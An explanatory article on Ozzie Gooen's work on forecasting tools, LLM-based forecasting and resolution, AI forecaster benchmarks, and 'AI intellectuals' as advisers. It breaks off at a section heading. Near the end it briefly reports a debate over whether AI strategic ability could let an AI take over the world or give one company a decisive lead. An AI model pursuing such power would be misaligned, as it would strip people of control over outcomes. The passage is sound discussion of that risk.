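# Ozzie Gooen's proposals for AI forecasting and better collective reasoning

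## Ozzie Gooen, QURI and the ideas behind the proposals

Ozzie Gooen is a software engineer and researcher who has worked since the mid-2010s on tools for forecasting and for estimating uncertain quantities. He mainly argues that people and institutions make many mistakes they would have foreseen with better reasoning, and that AI systems offering cheap, trustworthy judgment could prevent a good share of them. He thinks building such systems deserves dedicated work, especially while AI is changing the world quickly.

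In 2019 Gooen founded the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small nonprofit. According to the Foresight Institute's profile *Ozzie Gooen*, QURI aims to advance forecasting and epistemics to improve humanity's long-term future. Epistemics here means how a person, group or society forms, checks and shares beliefs. Since 2024 most of Gooen's proposals have relied on large language models (LLMs), AI models that learn from text to answer questions and carry out written tasks. Much of the thinking behind the proposals is older and grew out of forecasting.

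### How forecasters work and keep score

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probability of future events by weighing evidence instead of running a fixed statistical model. For example, a forecaster might read the news about a ceasefire, recall how often similar ceasefires have held, and settle on a 30% chance that it will collapse.

Forecasting tournaments give many people the same list of questions and rank them by accuracy once the answers are known. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents is a forecast of roughly 30%. Sites such as Metaculus combine the probabilities that their users submit, without any trading. Metaculus had about 10,000 registered users and more than 120,000 predictions when it applied for a grant in early 2019, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *Long Term Future Fund April 2019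 grant decisions* (2019). That charitable fund, which supports projects meant to improve the long-term future, also supported Gooen.

Every forecasting question needs a resolution, a decision about how it came out once the facts are in. This can be fiddly even when the answer is a number on a website. In Manifold's *How many USD will the Long Term Future Fund (LTFF) pay out*, traders bet on the fund's total payments for 2024. The fund's published data might lag behind its payments, so the rules allowed two extra months if the 2024 figures still looked incomplete, which meant somebody had to judge what "complete" meant. In February 2025 the question's creator confirmed that the data were complete and the total was $5.5 million, so the range from $4 million to $6 million won. A question like "did this policy do any good?" is far harder to resolve, and Gooen has put a lot of effort into questions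 of that kind.

The Manifold traders had to spread their bets over ten ranges. They gave 18% to the range that won, 19% to the one just above it and 6% to anything over $20 million. A list like this is a probability distribution, which describes how likely each possible value of an uncertain quantity is.

The Brier score is a common way to grade forecasters on yes-or-no questions. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Answering 0.5 to every question gives a score of 0.25, so an average above 0.25 is a bad sign.

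The squaring discourages exaggeration. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 0.9 gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. The expected score is always lowest when forecasters report the probability they believe.

Forecasters and planners also need numbers that nobody has measured. A Fermi estimate is a rough estimate of an unknown quantity, made by combining estimates of its parts. Guesstimate's *Documentation* uses the classic example, the number of piano tuners in a city, here Boston. Made-up but reasonable inputs would be 700,000 residents, one piano for every 100 residents, one tuning per piano per year, and 1,000 tunings per tuner per year. These give 7,000 pianos and 7 tuners.

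The answer of 7 looks more exact than it is. If the number of pianos and the number of tunings per piano could each be half or double the guess, the answer could be anywhere from about 2 to 28. To show this uncertainty, an estimator can replace each guess with a probability distribution and have a computer calculate the answer for thousands of random combinations of inputs. The results show how likely each answer in that range is, so a reader can see how uncertain the estimate is.

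Scaffolding, a term from AI engineering, is software around an LLM that fits it to a task, for example by adding search, databases or repeated calls. If someone asks a bare LLM whether a ceasefire will hold, it can draw only on its training. With scaffolding, it can also look up this week's news, fetch the record of earlier ceasefires and average ten separate answers.

### From Guesstimate to QURI

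Guesstimate, a spreadsheet whose cells can hold uncertain ranges instead of single numbers, was the first of Gooen's tools to find an audience. Online Journalism Blog's *A new data journalism tool* (2016) reported that he quit his job to build it and launched it on the last day of 2015. The article suggested it could be useful in newsrooms, which tend to dislike ambiguity, though Gooen mainly had a different group in mind.

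That group was effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to work out how to do the most good. Its members often compare projects by expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Gooen complained that several inputs to these calculations were usually very uncertain, but hardly anyone calculated how uncertain the result was. The tools for doing so were mostly expensive Excel add-ons and statistical packages that took a long time to learn.

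In 2017 Gooen joined the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University that studied large-scale risks and humanity's long-term prospects. By early 2019 he was working on Foretold, a forecasting application that let users submit full probability distributions. He had already received $20,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund and asked it for $70,000, mainly to hire a software engineer. The fund recommended a further grant.

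His application shows what he wanted before LLMs were a factor. He hoped that a powerful forecasting system would help effective altruists predict the future, see what is important and reach consensus on difficult topics. He wanted Foretold to handle more than 1,000 active questions at once, which he thought would take significant innovation in both the interface and the software behind it. A companion project, Ken, would let organizations keep their own structured databases, similar to private versions of Wikidata, the public database that supports Wikipedia.

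The plan for measuring success was less developed. In the short term, Gooen would track user activity, upvotes on the forum LessWrong and feedback from researchers. These measures can show that people like a tool, but not that it helped anyone make a better decision. He hoped to set up proper evaluation procedures later for many projects, including his own.

QURI followed the same year and was always small. Gooen's farewell post, *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* (2026), lists two full-time colleagues: Nuño Sempere, who did research for a few years, and then Slava Matyuhin, who worked on the software for Squiggle, QURI's programming language for estimates. For the last year it was mainly Gooen, with contractors. The board has included Ben Goldhaber, Jacob Lagerros, Andrew Critch and Abigail Olvera. QURI produced a lot for a team that size, with several software projects and more than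 90 posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. Isabel's *estimating everything everywhere always 1* surveys QURI's research agenda and describes it as software-heavy, with special attention to Squiggle and to estimating large utility functions, which state numerically how much someone values each of many possible outcomes.

QURI built these tools for what Gooen called "impactful researchers", who in practice were effective altruists and rationalists. The rationalist community overlaps with effective altruism, gathers around LessWrong and takes a strong interest in how to reason well. Readers have often asked Gooen why he didn't turn Guesstimate and Squiggle into a company. He answered in 2026 that the market was a niche, that reaching a large one would probably have meant changing the product, and that chasing commercial customers would have made it harder to help these researchers, his main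 goal. He was also much more motivated to work for altruists and nonprofits than to pursue enterprise deals. The choice gave QURI users who already liked putting numbers on their beliefs, so it remained unclear whether people without that habit, including most people who run governments and companies, would want the tools.

Funding came from the same circles. Gooen thanks the Foresight Institute, Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and some independent donors for their funding. By June 2022 QURI had received over $650,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $200,000 from the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, according to the EA Forum entry on QURI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $461,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2022 and $62,000 in 2024. Sempere separately received $10,000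 for Metaforecast, a search engine for predictions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results*.

The field was close-knit, and Gooen helped choose grants in 2021 as a guest manager of one of his earlier funders, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report. Funding was also precarious. The Future Fund and a later forecasting fund at Coefficient Giving both closed fairly quickly, and Gooen observed that most effective altruist funders now concentrate on areas such as technical AI safety and biological risk.

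QURI stopped new research and software development in June 2026, when Gooen left to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind. He then released a collection of unpublished drafts and notes, which he had organized and summarized with help from Anthropic's AI model Claude. Most of the documents were fairly old, and the earliest was from 2017.

### Forecasting what a careful judge would conclude

The clearest precursor to Gooen's AI proposals is his November 2018 post, *Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems* (Gooen, 2018). It lists things that groups of people would like to evaluate: the expected value of projects, the quality of research papers, the size of risks, and important actions that AI systems might take. Evaluating any of these carefully is slow and expensive. Gooen proposed evaluating only a few items very carefully and having other people predict the results of careful evaluation for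 the rest.

Gooen's example is a reviewer, Samantha, who scores research papers from 1 to 10. Many people trust her scores, but there are far too many papers for her to score them all. So over a month, a group of forecasters submits a probability distribution for the score she would give each paper in a batch of 100. At the end of the month, Samantha scores ten of the papers, chosen at random. After several rounds, everyone can see which forecasters predict her scores well and how best to combine their forecasts. The combined forecasts then serve as scores for the 90 papers she didn't read, backed by the forecasters' track record.

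The time saved can go into more careful reviews of the selected papers, whose scores anchor the system. Gooen suggested that a reviewer who would normally spend 4 hours on a paper might spend 40 on each selected one. For a batch of 100 papers with 10 selected, the total is 400 hours either way.

Because the papers are drawn at random, forecasters don't know which ones Samantha will read, so they have a reason to take all of them seriously. Gooen also considered letting the judge challenge the predictions that seemed most doubtful. This might use the judge's time better, but forecasters might then focus on the items they expected the judge to choose.

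Gooen acknowledged that the forecasters are predicting Samantha's judgments rather than the truth. If she overrates papers with elegant statistics, a good forecaster will overrate them too. His partial answer was that because the judging is separate from the work of covering many papers, people can test and improve it thoroughly, and they can look for a judge whom organizations with significant disagreements all trust. This would help with carelessness and partisan bias, but less with an error that all of those organizations share.

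Long delays add another difficulty, because someone has to be there to judge. *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel*, a note on LessWrong, applies the scheme to a question about how much a policy added to a country's GDP over a decade, with a trusted judge giving the answer in ten years. Gooen suspected that organizers could spend little on the judge in such a system. He thought individuals were too likely to drop out over several years, and preferred organizations with trusts or other legal arrangements to make sure the judgments happened. The economist Robin Hanson published a similar scheme one day after Gooen's post. In it, each scientific paper has a small chance of a thorough review by historians in, say, 30 years, and traders bet on the verdict in the meantime.

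Gooen had doubts about using markets for this. He wrote in the comments that he had not seen anyone subsidize prediction markets well for even a few dozen useful questions, and his system would need thousands. He thought that stating a probability and moving on would take much less work per question.

One commenter pointed out that traders can profit by exaggerating a project's value. Suppose people bet on how much good a project would do, and the bets count only if the project goes ahead. The current estimate is 10, one trader knows that the true figure is 15, and the funder will act only at 17. If the trader moves the estimate to 15, the project doesn't go ahead and the trader earns nothing. If the trader moves it to 17, the project goes ahead, and the trader gains more on the move from 10 to 15 than they lose on the move from 15 to 17. Samantha's random draw avoids this problem because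 a paper's chance of review doesn't depend on its predicted score. The problem returns if forecasts decide which projects go ahead and only those projects are evaluated. Gooen replied that an ideal system would also estimate how much each forecast was worth, including its effect on decisions, and pay people accordingly, and that experiments were the most practical way forward. That is a reasonable research plan, but it doesn't solve the commenter's problem.

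Gooen's scheme included AI from the start. He expected that once people had made enough predictions, developers could train machine learning systems to take over, with the human forecasters as a "bootstrapping" stage. He also imagined an AI system recommending decisions while a human judge, perhaps assisted by software, checked a sample of them or challenged the doubtful ones. He credited Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Ought, a nonprofit that tried to put alignment ideas into practice, with very similar ideas. They focused more on how AI systems learn, while he was then mostly interested in versions with human forecasters.

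The human versions needed a crowd, and the crowd needed time, pay and a website that could handle thousands of questions. LLMs offered a way to do without the crowd. They had become a main subject of Gooen's writing by June 2024, when he published pieces including *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI* and *My Current Claims and Cruxes on LLM Forecasting & Epistemics*. An LLM can read a paper and guess Samantha's score without first learning from thousands of human guesses, and it can do the same for the other 99 papers in the batch that afternoon.

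## Having AI do most of the work of forecasting and estimation

In June 2024 Gooen published *My Current Claims and Cruxes on LLM Forecasting & Epistemics*, a long, admittedly rough set of notes on what LLMs could do for forecasting. Its main idea is the LLM-based epistemic process, or LEP. An epistemic process is any procedure for analyzing an uncertain topic, whether carried out by a single journalist or a large arrangement of people and software. In an LEP, LLMs do most or all of the work, and other people can repeat the process. Gooen thought LLMs might start with about 10% of the labor and gradually take on more.

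### One question from start to finish

Suppose a city council is deciding whether to make its buses free for two years. An LEP would start by gathering data, such as ridership records, the transport budget and results from other cities that abolished fares. It would save its findings in a world model, a set of assumptions stored as text, probabilities and small programs. Another LEP, working on parking charges, could later reuse the first one's findings on how local drivers respond to prices.

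Some of the information the council needs won't be written down anywhere. The LEP might email the bus company's head of scheduling to ask how many more passengers the rush-hour buses can hold, and offer to pay for an answer. Gooen wanted these systems to choose their questions by how much the answers would improve the final estimate.

The next step is numeric modeling. Suppose passengers make 20 million trips a year at an average fare of $1.50, so making buses free costs the city $30 million a year. If ridership rises by 40% and a fifth of the new trips replace car trips, the policy removes 1.6 million car trips at a cost of about $19 each. If the rise could be from 20% to 60%, and the share of new trips that replace car trips from 10% to 30%, the cost per car trip removed could be from $8 to $75. Gooen suggested estimating the same quantity in several very different ways and mixing the answers.

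The LEP would then write questions relevant to the choice, such as "If the council abolishes fares in January, will ridership over the next twelve months be at least 30% higher than this year?" The LEP might forecast a 65% chance, then resolve the question a year later from the published figures. The councillors would see a short page with the costs, the forecast and the main reasons for it. Many people misread probabilities, so Gooen wanted developers to test whether readers understood them.

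He claimed that LLMs could automate almost all of these steps, but not that they would do so cheaply or well. Writing good questions, for example, is hard. Ryan Adler, who writes forecasting questions for a living, tried to get good ones from leading LLMs and described their failures in *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can't Ask the Right Questions* (2025). FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, got further by generating far more questions than it needed. Its software produced 14,073 fully specified questions, and automated checks for ambiguity, difficulty and duplication cut them to 1,499.

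### Forecasting without a crowd

Gooen thought AI forecasts could be built into other software, such as an insurer's system for unusual claims or a company's project budgets. Many people instead imagine AI forecasters as extra contestants in prediction markets and tournaments, which he considered a decent first guess but a poor picture of the long run. Markets and tournaments have prizes, deadlines and formal resolutions largely because people need a reason to take part. A trained LLM works without prizes and is available whenever someone has a question, and there is little need for dozens of AI systems to compete on each question.

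Gooen also saw a safety benefit. A large public market on whether someone will be assassinated could reward the assassin, but privately asking an AI system that takes no actions in the world wouldn't create that incentive.

AI systems can already produce forecasts on demand. The blogger Scott Alexander tried FutureSearch's product for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published in 2026. He asked whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. After five minutes and $8 of computing, the system produced a forecast of 7%, citing 212 sources. A rival system from the startup Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster, someone with an exceptional forecasting record, gave 5–10%. The agreement is encouraging, but all three could be wrong, and nobody will know until 2040. Alexander still wants prediction markets for cases where AI systems disagree, because a market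 price is a shared number that no single AI company controls.

Gooen also argued that LLMs are much easier to study than human forecasters. Ten researchers can work on the same version of a model at once, change one part of its instructions and run it 500 times. They can publish its worst mistakes without embarrassing anyone. They can also partly recreate the past by giving a model only documents from before a certain date, which doesn't work with people because they can't forget what they have learned since.

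Recreating the past has proved difficult. Metaculus's review, *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), cites an experiment that asked LLMs to pretend not to know how events had turned out. Their Brier scores differed by 52% from those of models that really didn't know. Gooen had warned that researchers should rarely test a model on events from before its release. He also conceded that an LEP with a lot of scaffolding is harder to study, because developers change it often and may be unable to restore an old version. He therefore wanted some portable LEPs, with fixed versions that researchers could share and run themselves.

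Gooen expected forecasting to be automated gradually, as with self-driving cars. Software first helps the driver, then handles most trips with occasional oversight, but driving anywhere without a human remains very hard. He therefore preferred to ask what percentage of forecasting work LLMs do, rather than when they will "beat humans". He also worried that bots would slowly take over sites like Metaculus and drive away their human users.

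### Forecasts written as programs

A month before the LEP post, Gooen proposed a new format for forecasts in *Scorable Functions*. A scorable function is a program that gives a forecast for any input in a stated range, and that a platform can score later. One of his examples takes the US unemployment rate, the central bank's interest rate and any month from January 2024 to December 2026, and returns a probability distribution for inflation in that month.

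For example, a forecaster might think in January that an event has a 90% chance of happening this year, and that the chance will fall to 10% by December if it still hasn't happened. They could update the number every week or write a bot to do so. With a scorable function, they submit the formula once, and readers can see in advance how the forecast will change. Functions can also build on each other. Multiplying a function that estimates a person's remaining working years by one that estimates average salary gives an estimate of their remaining lifetime earnings.

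For the bus decision, a function could take any fare from zero to $3 and return a distribution for ridership. This is much more useful to the council than a single probability. But the platform can score only the forecast for the fare that the council chooses. If buses become free, the platform can judge the forecast for a $1 fare only indirectly, by how well the same function predicts ridership in other cities.

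Some platforms already do narrower versions of this. Kaggle runs contestants' models on hidden data, and the hedge fund Numerai scores outside models on live market data. General forecasting is harder to put into code. In a comment on the proposal, dschwarz, chief executive of FutureSearch, welcomed the idea but said that writing forecasts as functions is hard even for skilled programmers, since most forecasters rely heavily on intuition.

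LLMs can help write the code, but they also made Gooen much less keen on scorable functions. He later said that people will ask an LLM for a forecast when they need one, and it can build a suitable model on the spot. He thought scoring the LLM itself would then matter more. This also made a large store of ready-made models, one of the hopes behind QURI's website Squiggle Hub, look less valuable.

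### Fixed systems as baselines and judges

Brier scores are hard to compare across different sets of questions, because some sets are much easier than others. Gooen's solution was to run a well-known, fixed LEP on the same questions at the same time and measure how far a new system beats it. Here is an invented case with three questions:

| Outcome | New system | Squared error | Baseline | Squared error |
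|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Mean** | | **0.097** | | **0.19** |

The new system beats the baseline by about 0.093. Three questions are too few to prove anything, but a gap that size over several hundred questions would be impressive. If the questions had been very easy, both systems would have scored well and the gap would have been small.

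Gooen raised the idea again in the comments on *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking*, asking for good public bots that others could use as a baseline. Metaculus replied that its simple template bot was public and had done well against the other entrants when run with a strong model. Gooen recognized that a fixed baseline becomes outdated. The Metaculus review cites a test in which LLMs' accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data aged. A new system could therefore look better each year just because its baseline was getting worse.

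A fixed LEP could also act as a judge. "Will project X generally be considered a failure in 2026?" is a bad market question because traders can't tell how a human judge will interpret it. Gooen would instead ask what verdict a named LEP will give in 2026, averaged over 20 runs. Traders could test the LEP beforehand on invented news. In the bus example, the council could use such a judge to decide whether free fares did more good than spending the same money on more frequent buses.

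Averaging smooths out random differences between runs. If 13 of 20 runs call a project a failure, the result is 0.65, and another 20 runs should give something similar. But averaging can't remove a bias that all the runs share, which was also the problem with relying on Samantha's paper scores. Traders who are allowed to rehearse with the judge might also learn which kinds of article sway it and then publish some.

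Disputes over real money have made the idea more attractive. Traders put more than $6 million into contracts on Venezuela's 2024 presidential election. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, but the opposition and international observers alleged fraud, so traders disagreed about which account should count. *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, from a16z crypto, proposes choosing a specific LLM judge in advance and recording the choice on a blockchain so nobody can change it later.

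Gooen returned to the subject in January 2025 with *AI for Resolving Forecasting Questions: An Early Exploration*. FutureSearch has since found that AI agents struggle to show that something did not happen, particularly in obscure bureaucratic matters. An agent can easily find a bus company's announcement, for example, but showing that there was no announcement takes much more searching, and the agent may still have missed one.

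Gooen has also suggested forecasting how a trusted future AI would rate a current strategy. An AI system in 2035 could draw on a decade of results and might reason better than any judge today. However, nobody can practice with a system that doesn't exist yet. Forecasters would have to predict its values as well as its findings, and everyone would need to agree beforehand on how to choose it.

### Questions that capture a real decision

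In a comment on the LEP post, Dan Spokojny accepted that LLMs might write and answer ordinary forecasting questions well. He doubted that they could turn the options in a real decision into conditional questions, judge the probabilities accurately, and get decision-makers to use the results. He expected better results in repetitive fields like insurance than in politics.

Spokojny gave the example of a treaty that the US had failed for two decades to get a foreign government to sign. A forecast might give it a 10% chance of being signed within a year. Then a new ambassador tries something nobody has tried, meeting every member of the country's parliament to ask for public support, and the government signs. Spokojny doubted that an LLM would know enough about the situation to come up with that plan.

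Gooen answered that scorable functions can handle conditional questions, that people also answer such questions badly, and that developers could create plenty of practice cases for AI. He asked for a concrete task on which LLMs would do much worse than people. Spokojny suggested giving forecasters options from both LLMs and people and seeing whose they preferred. Gooen agreed that some human invention would be hard to beat for a while, but thought AI could automate a lot of the more generic strategic work, such as some of what hedge fund researchers do.

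Spokojny's contest is a good idea, but it relies on forecasts of what each option would achieve, and he already doubted conditional forecasts. Even accurate conditional forecasts can mislead. Suppose the council will abolish bus fares only if gasoline prices soar. Ridership is then likely to be high if the council abolishes fares, partly because driving has become expensive. A council that wants to know what free fares would do could mistake the effect of gasoline prices for the effect of free fares.

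Alexander points out that people can ask an AI forecaster for the causal effect, whereas a market has to pay out on something observable. FutureSearch added a feature for this after reading a draft of his essay. Asking for the causal effect is more useful, but nobody can check the answer directly, because the city can't both abolish fares and keep them. So Gooen's reply shows that LLMs can answer questions like these, but not how to tell which answers to trust.

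### Harms and the self-checking loop

Gooen concedes that better forecasting could do harm. AI companies might use it to develop more powerful systems faster without becoming more careful. Repressive governments might use it to control their populations, and companies might exploit customers whose behavior they can predict better than the customers themselves can. He thinks the benefits will probably outweigh these harms. Better forecasting should also help AI companies, and the groups able to restrain them, see dangers, and governments could protect consumers and help spread the tools widely. But he says a crux is whether AI companies will adopt the tools much faster than everyone else without learning anything useful about safety from them.

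He also suggested that a "self-enforcing loop" could cap the harm from altruistic work in this area. Developers would use their own tools to estimate whether further improvements were worthwhile, and stop if the estimates turned negative.

This is a good habit for a nonprofit, but "cap" is too strong. The loop restrains only developers who want to do good, and they can't take back software that a secret police force has already copied. It also depends on the forecasts that are hardest to check, because the effects of improving a tool may take decades to appear, whereas the tool can earn a reputation on hundreds of three-month questions.

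People also have to accept the AI's answer. Alexander asked two AI forecasters about a US–China treaty to slow AI development, a goal his movement was putting a lot of money and energy into. One gave it a 1% chance and the other 2.2%. He remained hopeful because he thought such an unusual question was probably outside their expertise, but he admitted that he had rejected them the first time they seriously challenged his worldview. He may be right about the treaty, but a developer whose tool recommended shutting down the project could make the same argument, and would also have a job to protect.

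### How accurate AI forecasters have become

Gooen's proposals are much more useful if AI forecasts are good. According to *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), models from 2023 often did about as well as random guessing. By mid-2025 the leading models had improved a lot but still trailed Metaculus's best forecasters.

Metaculus compared a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best bots in four consecutive quarters. Both teams answered the same questions before anyone knew the outcomes. On a scale where zero means a tie, the bots scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, then −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0. Only the −8.9 was statistically compatible with a tie. The professionals clearly won, but the last contest was in the second quarter of 2025.

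ForecastBench, a separate benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, showed a smaller gap in October 2025. Superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for GPT-4.5. The median member of the public had fallen from second to 22nd in a year as LLMs moved up. The benchmark's standard bots work without current news, so the gap probably overstates how far the best complete systems trailed superforecasters.

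By May 2026 the best off-the-shelf models, with access to news but little other scaffolding, scored close to the combined forecast of Metaculus's users, though still about 16 points behind the professionals. Alexander extended the trend to July and added an allowance for scaffolding, which put the best AI systems at around 31 points and the professionals at 36. He concluded that the AI systems would match the professionals in about six months.

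Some AI systems were already competing with the best individuals. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with about 50 questions, people took the top two places and Preseen's bot came third. Partway through the summer Cup, Preseen's bot was 40th, but two other bots and two people from the spring top ten were in the top ten again. Luck affects the rankings a lot with so few questions, and Alexander reasonably called the contest a statistical dead heat.

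Rankings can also overstate the skill of bots that answer nearly every question. A simple Metaculus bot using Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring Cup, but it also ranked 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

AI forecasters have also made money in markets. One founder told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. That is strong evidence that it could find mispriced bets. Speed helps, because an AI system can check hundreds of markets a week, while a person might spend hours on one. Comparing forecasts with market prices question by question is a better test of accuracy. AIA Forecaster scored 0.1002 in such a test on 64 live markets in August 2025, but 64 questions were too few to show whether it was better or worse than the market.

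Researchers can get larger samples by testing AI on questions that have already resolved, but these tests can reveal the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) compares some of them to a time traveler from 2035 asking whether people will find alien life before 2040. The traveler could already know the answer only if it were yes, so the forecaster can infer it. Search engines can also reveal answers, because web pages often carry the wrong date. The live contests therefore deserve more weight, even though they are small.

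These results suggest that by mid-2026 the best AI systems roughly matched top individual forecasters on short-term public questions, while a team of professionals was probably still a little better. By simple extrapolation, AI would match superforecasters on ForecastBench in about November 2026, and basic bots would match Metaculus's professionals in about June 2027. The researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because so much of the remaining error is due to chance.

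AI forecasts are so much cheaper than human ones that matching human accuracy would be enough for much of what Gooen wants. The bigger gap is in test coverage, since Metaculus found no benchmark that used an organization's private information to answer questions about its own projects, hires or strategy. A cheap forecaster would be most useful for these decisions, and AI might be noticeably worse at forecasting them.

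### Scaffolding or better models

Gooen expected ambitious LEPs to need a lot of scaffolding, which is expensive to build, and he doubted that people would build great scaffolding to win prizes of less than $50,000. He also noted that AI companies might build the abilities that scaffolding provides into their models. For instance, outside software can help an LLM plan a long task, but developers were already training models to plan by themselves. If most improvements come that way, a small nonprofit has much less to contribute.

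Lukas Finnveden addressed the problem later in 2024 in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, which cites Gooen's post. He advised working on problems that more computing power and commercial companies wouldn't solve by default. He thought it wasn't enough for scaffolding to work today, because a better model might soon make it unnecessary.

Metaculus's tournaments have since tested this fairly directly. In the first four quarters, the choice of model mattered most, and simple bots that asked a leading model for a forecast in a single step could finish in the top five. By fall 2025, 34 of 39 surveyed bot makers used a leading model, and differences in scaffolding began to show in the results. The top five scaffolded bots beat an unscaffolded baseline by 5 to 11 points per question. Models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so that lead equaled roughly 6 to 12 months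 of model progress, and Metaculus estimates it at nine months.

The winning bots made about 28 LLM calls per question, compared with 7 for the others, and bots that used more research sources tended to score better. Total development time made little difference. FutureSearch improved its Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132 by splitting a question into three to five smaller ones, forecasting those and using the results in the final forecast.

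Scaffolding clearly helps, and its makers can often move it to a newer model and keep some of the advantage. But a nine-month lead, which can make a trader rich, is too short for a nonprofit hoping to improve how institutions reason over the next decade. Alexander also expects the large AI companies to copy the startups' methods fairly easily. Finnveden's test therefore favors public baselines, trusted judges and trials inside real organizations over another general forecasting bot.

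Gooen had wanted QURI to build large collections of connected mathematical models that forecasters could reuse, but he came to think there is little point in saving a model that an LLM can write when someone needs it. He still saw value in saving insights that take a lot of work to find and are useful for many questions. For an estimate of OpenAI's revenue, for example, a system might store two considerations that people often miss and the name of an unusually good source, and leave the arithmetic to a later LLM.

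## AI as adviser and overseer of people in power

Gooen has proposed using AI for more than forecasting, both to advise powerful people and to keep watch on them. A forecast of bus ridership helps a council that has already thought of making buses free, but somebody still has to come up with the options, decide what matters, and notice conflicts of interest, such as the transport chief's brother owning the bus company.

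### AI intellectuals

Gooen calls the adviser an AI intellectual, meaning software that matches respected human thinkers at strategic analysis and judgment. *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* (Gooen, 2025) lists questions it should answer well: which public companies would gain most from firing their chief executives, what strategic mistakes Microsoft is making, and what the top 30 health measures are for most people. He thought that developers could build capable systems with the AI of early 2025 and that few groups were trying.

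He points out that the writers his community trusts most, such as Scott Alexander, work mainly from public information and careful analysis. He also claims that most executives spend less than 20% of their time on high-level strategy. If so, companies probably chose them for a long list of other skills, and software might outdo them at strategy fairly easily. This argument is stronger for bloggers than for executives. A blogger's sources are mostly online, but a chief executive may know that the best factory manager is about to quit, and an AI adviser can't take that into account unless someone tells it.

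Skeptics told Gooen that AI can't handle deep uncertainty, think of its own questions or produce truly original ideas. He answered that he had rarely seen anyone argue for these claims rigorously and that he would bet against them, but he didn't rebut them one by one.

Sanjay, a commenter on the EA Forum, argued that an AI system might well give better answers than the people who now handle such questions, but that people may never trust it enough to use it because this is hard to test. Gooen agreed that testing is difficult and suggested several partial tests. Developers could ask the system to predict what particular experts would conclude after long deliberation, have it play strategy games like Civilization 5, or score its forecasts. He expected decent systems to forecast in many fields about as well as Metaculus users who spend ten hours on each question. They should also rarely contradict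 themselves or make things up, flag any claim that the user might dispute, and come with a forecast of how better AI systems will evaluate their advice in 10 to 40 years.

These tests would catch a careless system, but they wouldn't show that a company was right to fire its chief executive, because nobody can see how the company would have done if it had kept them. Gooen's best reply is that tests can't settle whether human strategists are right about such decisions either, and most strategists would refuse to take the tests. A board choosing between an AI adviser with mediocre scores and a consultant with no scores has some reason to prefer the AI.

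### "2x" and "100x" advisers

Gooen thinks AI advice could be safer than what people rely on now. Many people already defer to human intellectuals, who have their own biases and limitations. He finds it plausible that developers could build a "2x AI intellectual", roughly twice as effective as the top human intellectuals and more honest and transparent. People who switched to it would be better off, and it should be at least as good as human experts at spotting dangers in the next generation of AI.

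Gooen is less confident about a "100x AI intellectual", especially if developers reach it quickly and without adequate safety measures. He therefore recommends building the 2x version first and using it to help decide whether and how to go further.

Going slowly is sensible, but "twice as effective" has no unit, so it's unclear how anyone would know when to stop and ask for advice. The argument also assumes that the 2x system is more reliable than the human alternatives, which Sanjay doubted people could test. Pundits make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, but if most governments consult the same AI system, they will all make its mistakes at once.

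A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* worried that strategic ability might be the last step before AI powerful enough to take over the world. In that case, work on AI strategists would bring the danger closer. The commenter preferred a more passive AI that could replace academia as the main authority on what is true.

Gooen suggested the name "strategic determinism" for this kind of view. It assumes that strategic thinking is the main bottleneck in AI progress. Once somebody solved it, AI would improve itself rapidly, the company that owned it might gain a decisive lead, and people could no longer do much to change the outcome. Gooen found this "too clean". He expected AI to get better at different parts of strategy over a long period, with limited benefits from each. A company with a 10% better strategist might become 5% more effective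 per year. He also expected "idiot savants", systems that make a fortune in coding or finance but reason badly about much else.

This makes a sudden jump less likely, but it also lowers the benefits. If better strategy helps AI companies only modestly, it may help AI safety researchers only modestly too. Gooen's case depends on strategic advice helping more with safety than with building powerful AI. He suggests ways to favor safety, such as making the systems slow and expensive, giving them little power to act, and using the best of them early to guide AI safety strategy. A safety group that wants one good answer a month could tolerate a slow, expensive system more easily than a company that wants to run thousands of copies.

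Gooen also rejects the worry that delegating to AI means losing control. People leave the design of their refrigerators to engineers, and he expects many questions of government to become just as boring. But everyone wants the same thing from a refrigerator, while a tax law takes money from some people and gives it to others, so they will still care who decides.

### Watching the people at the top

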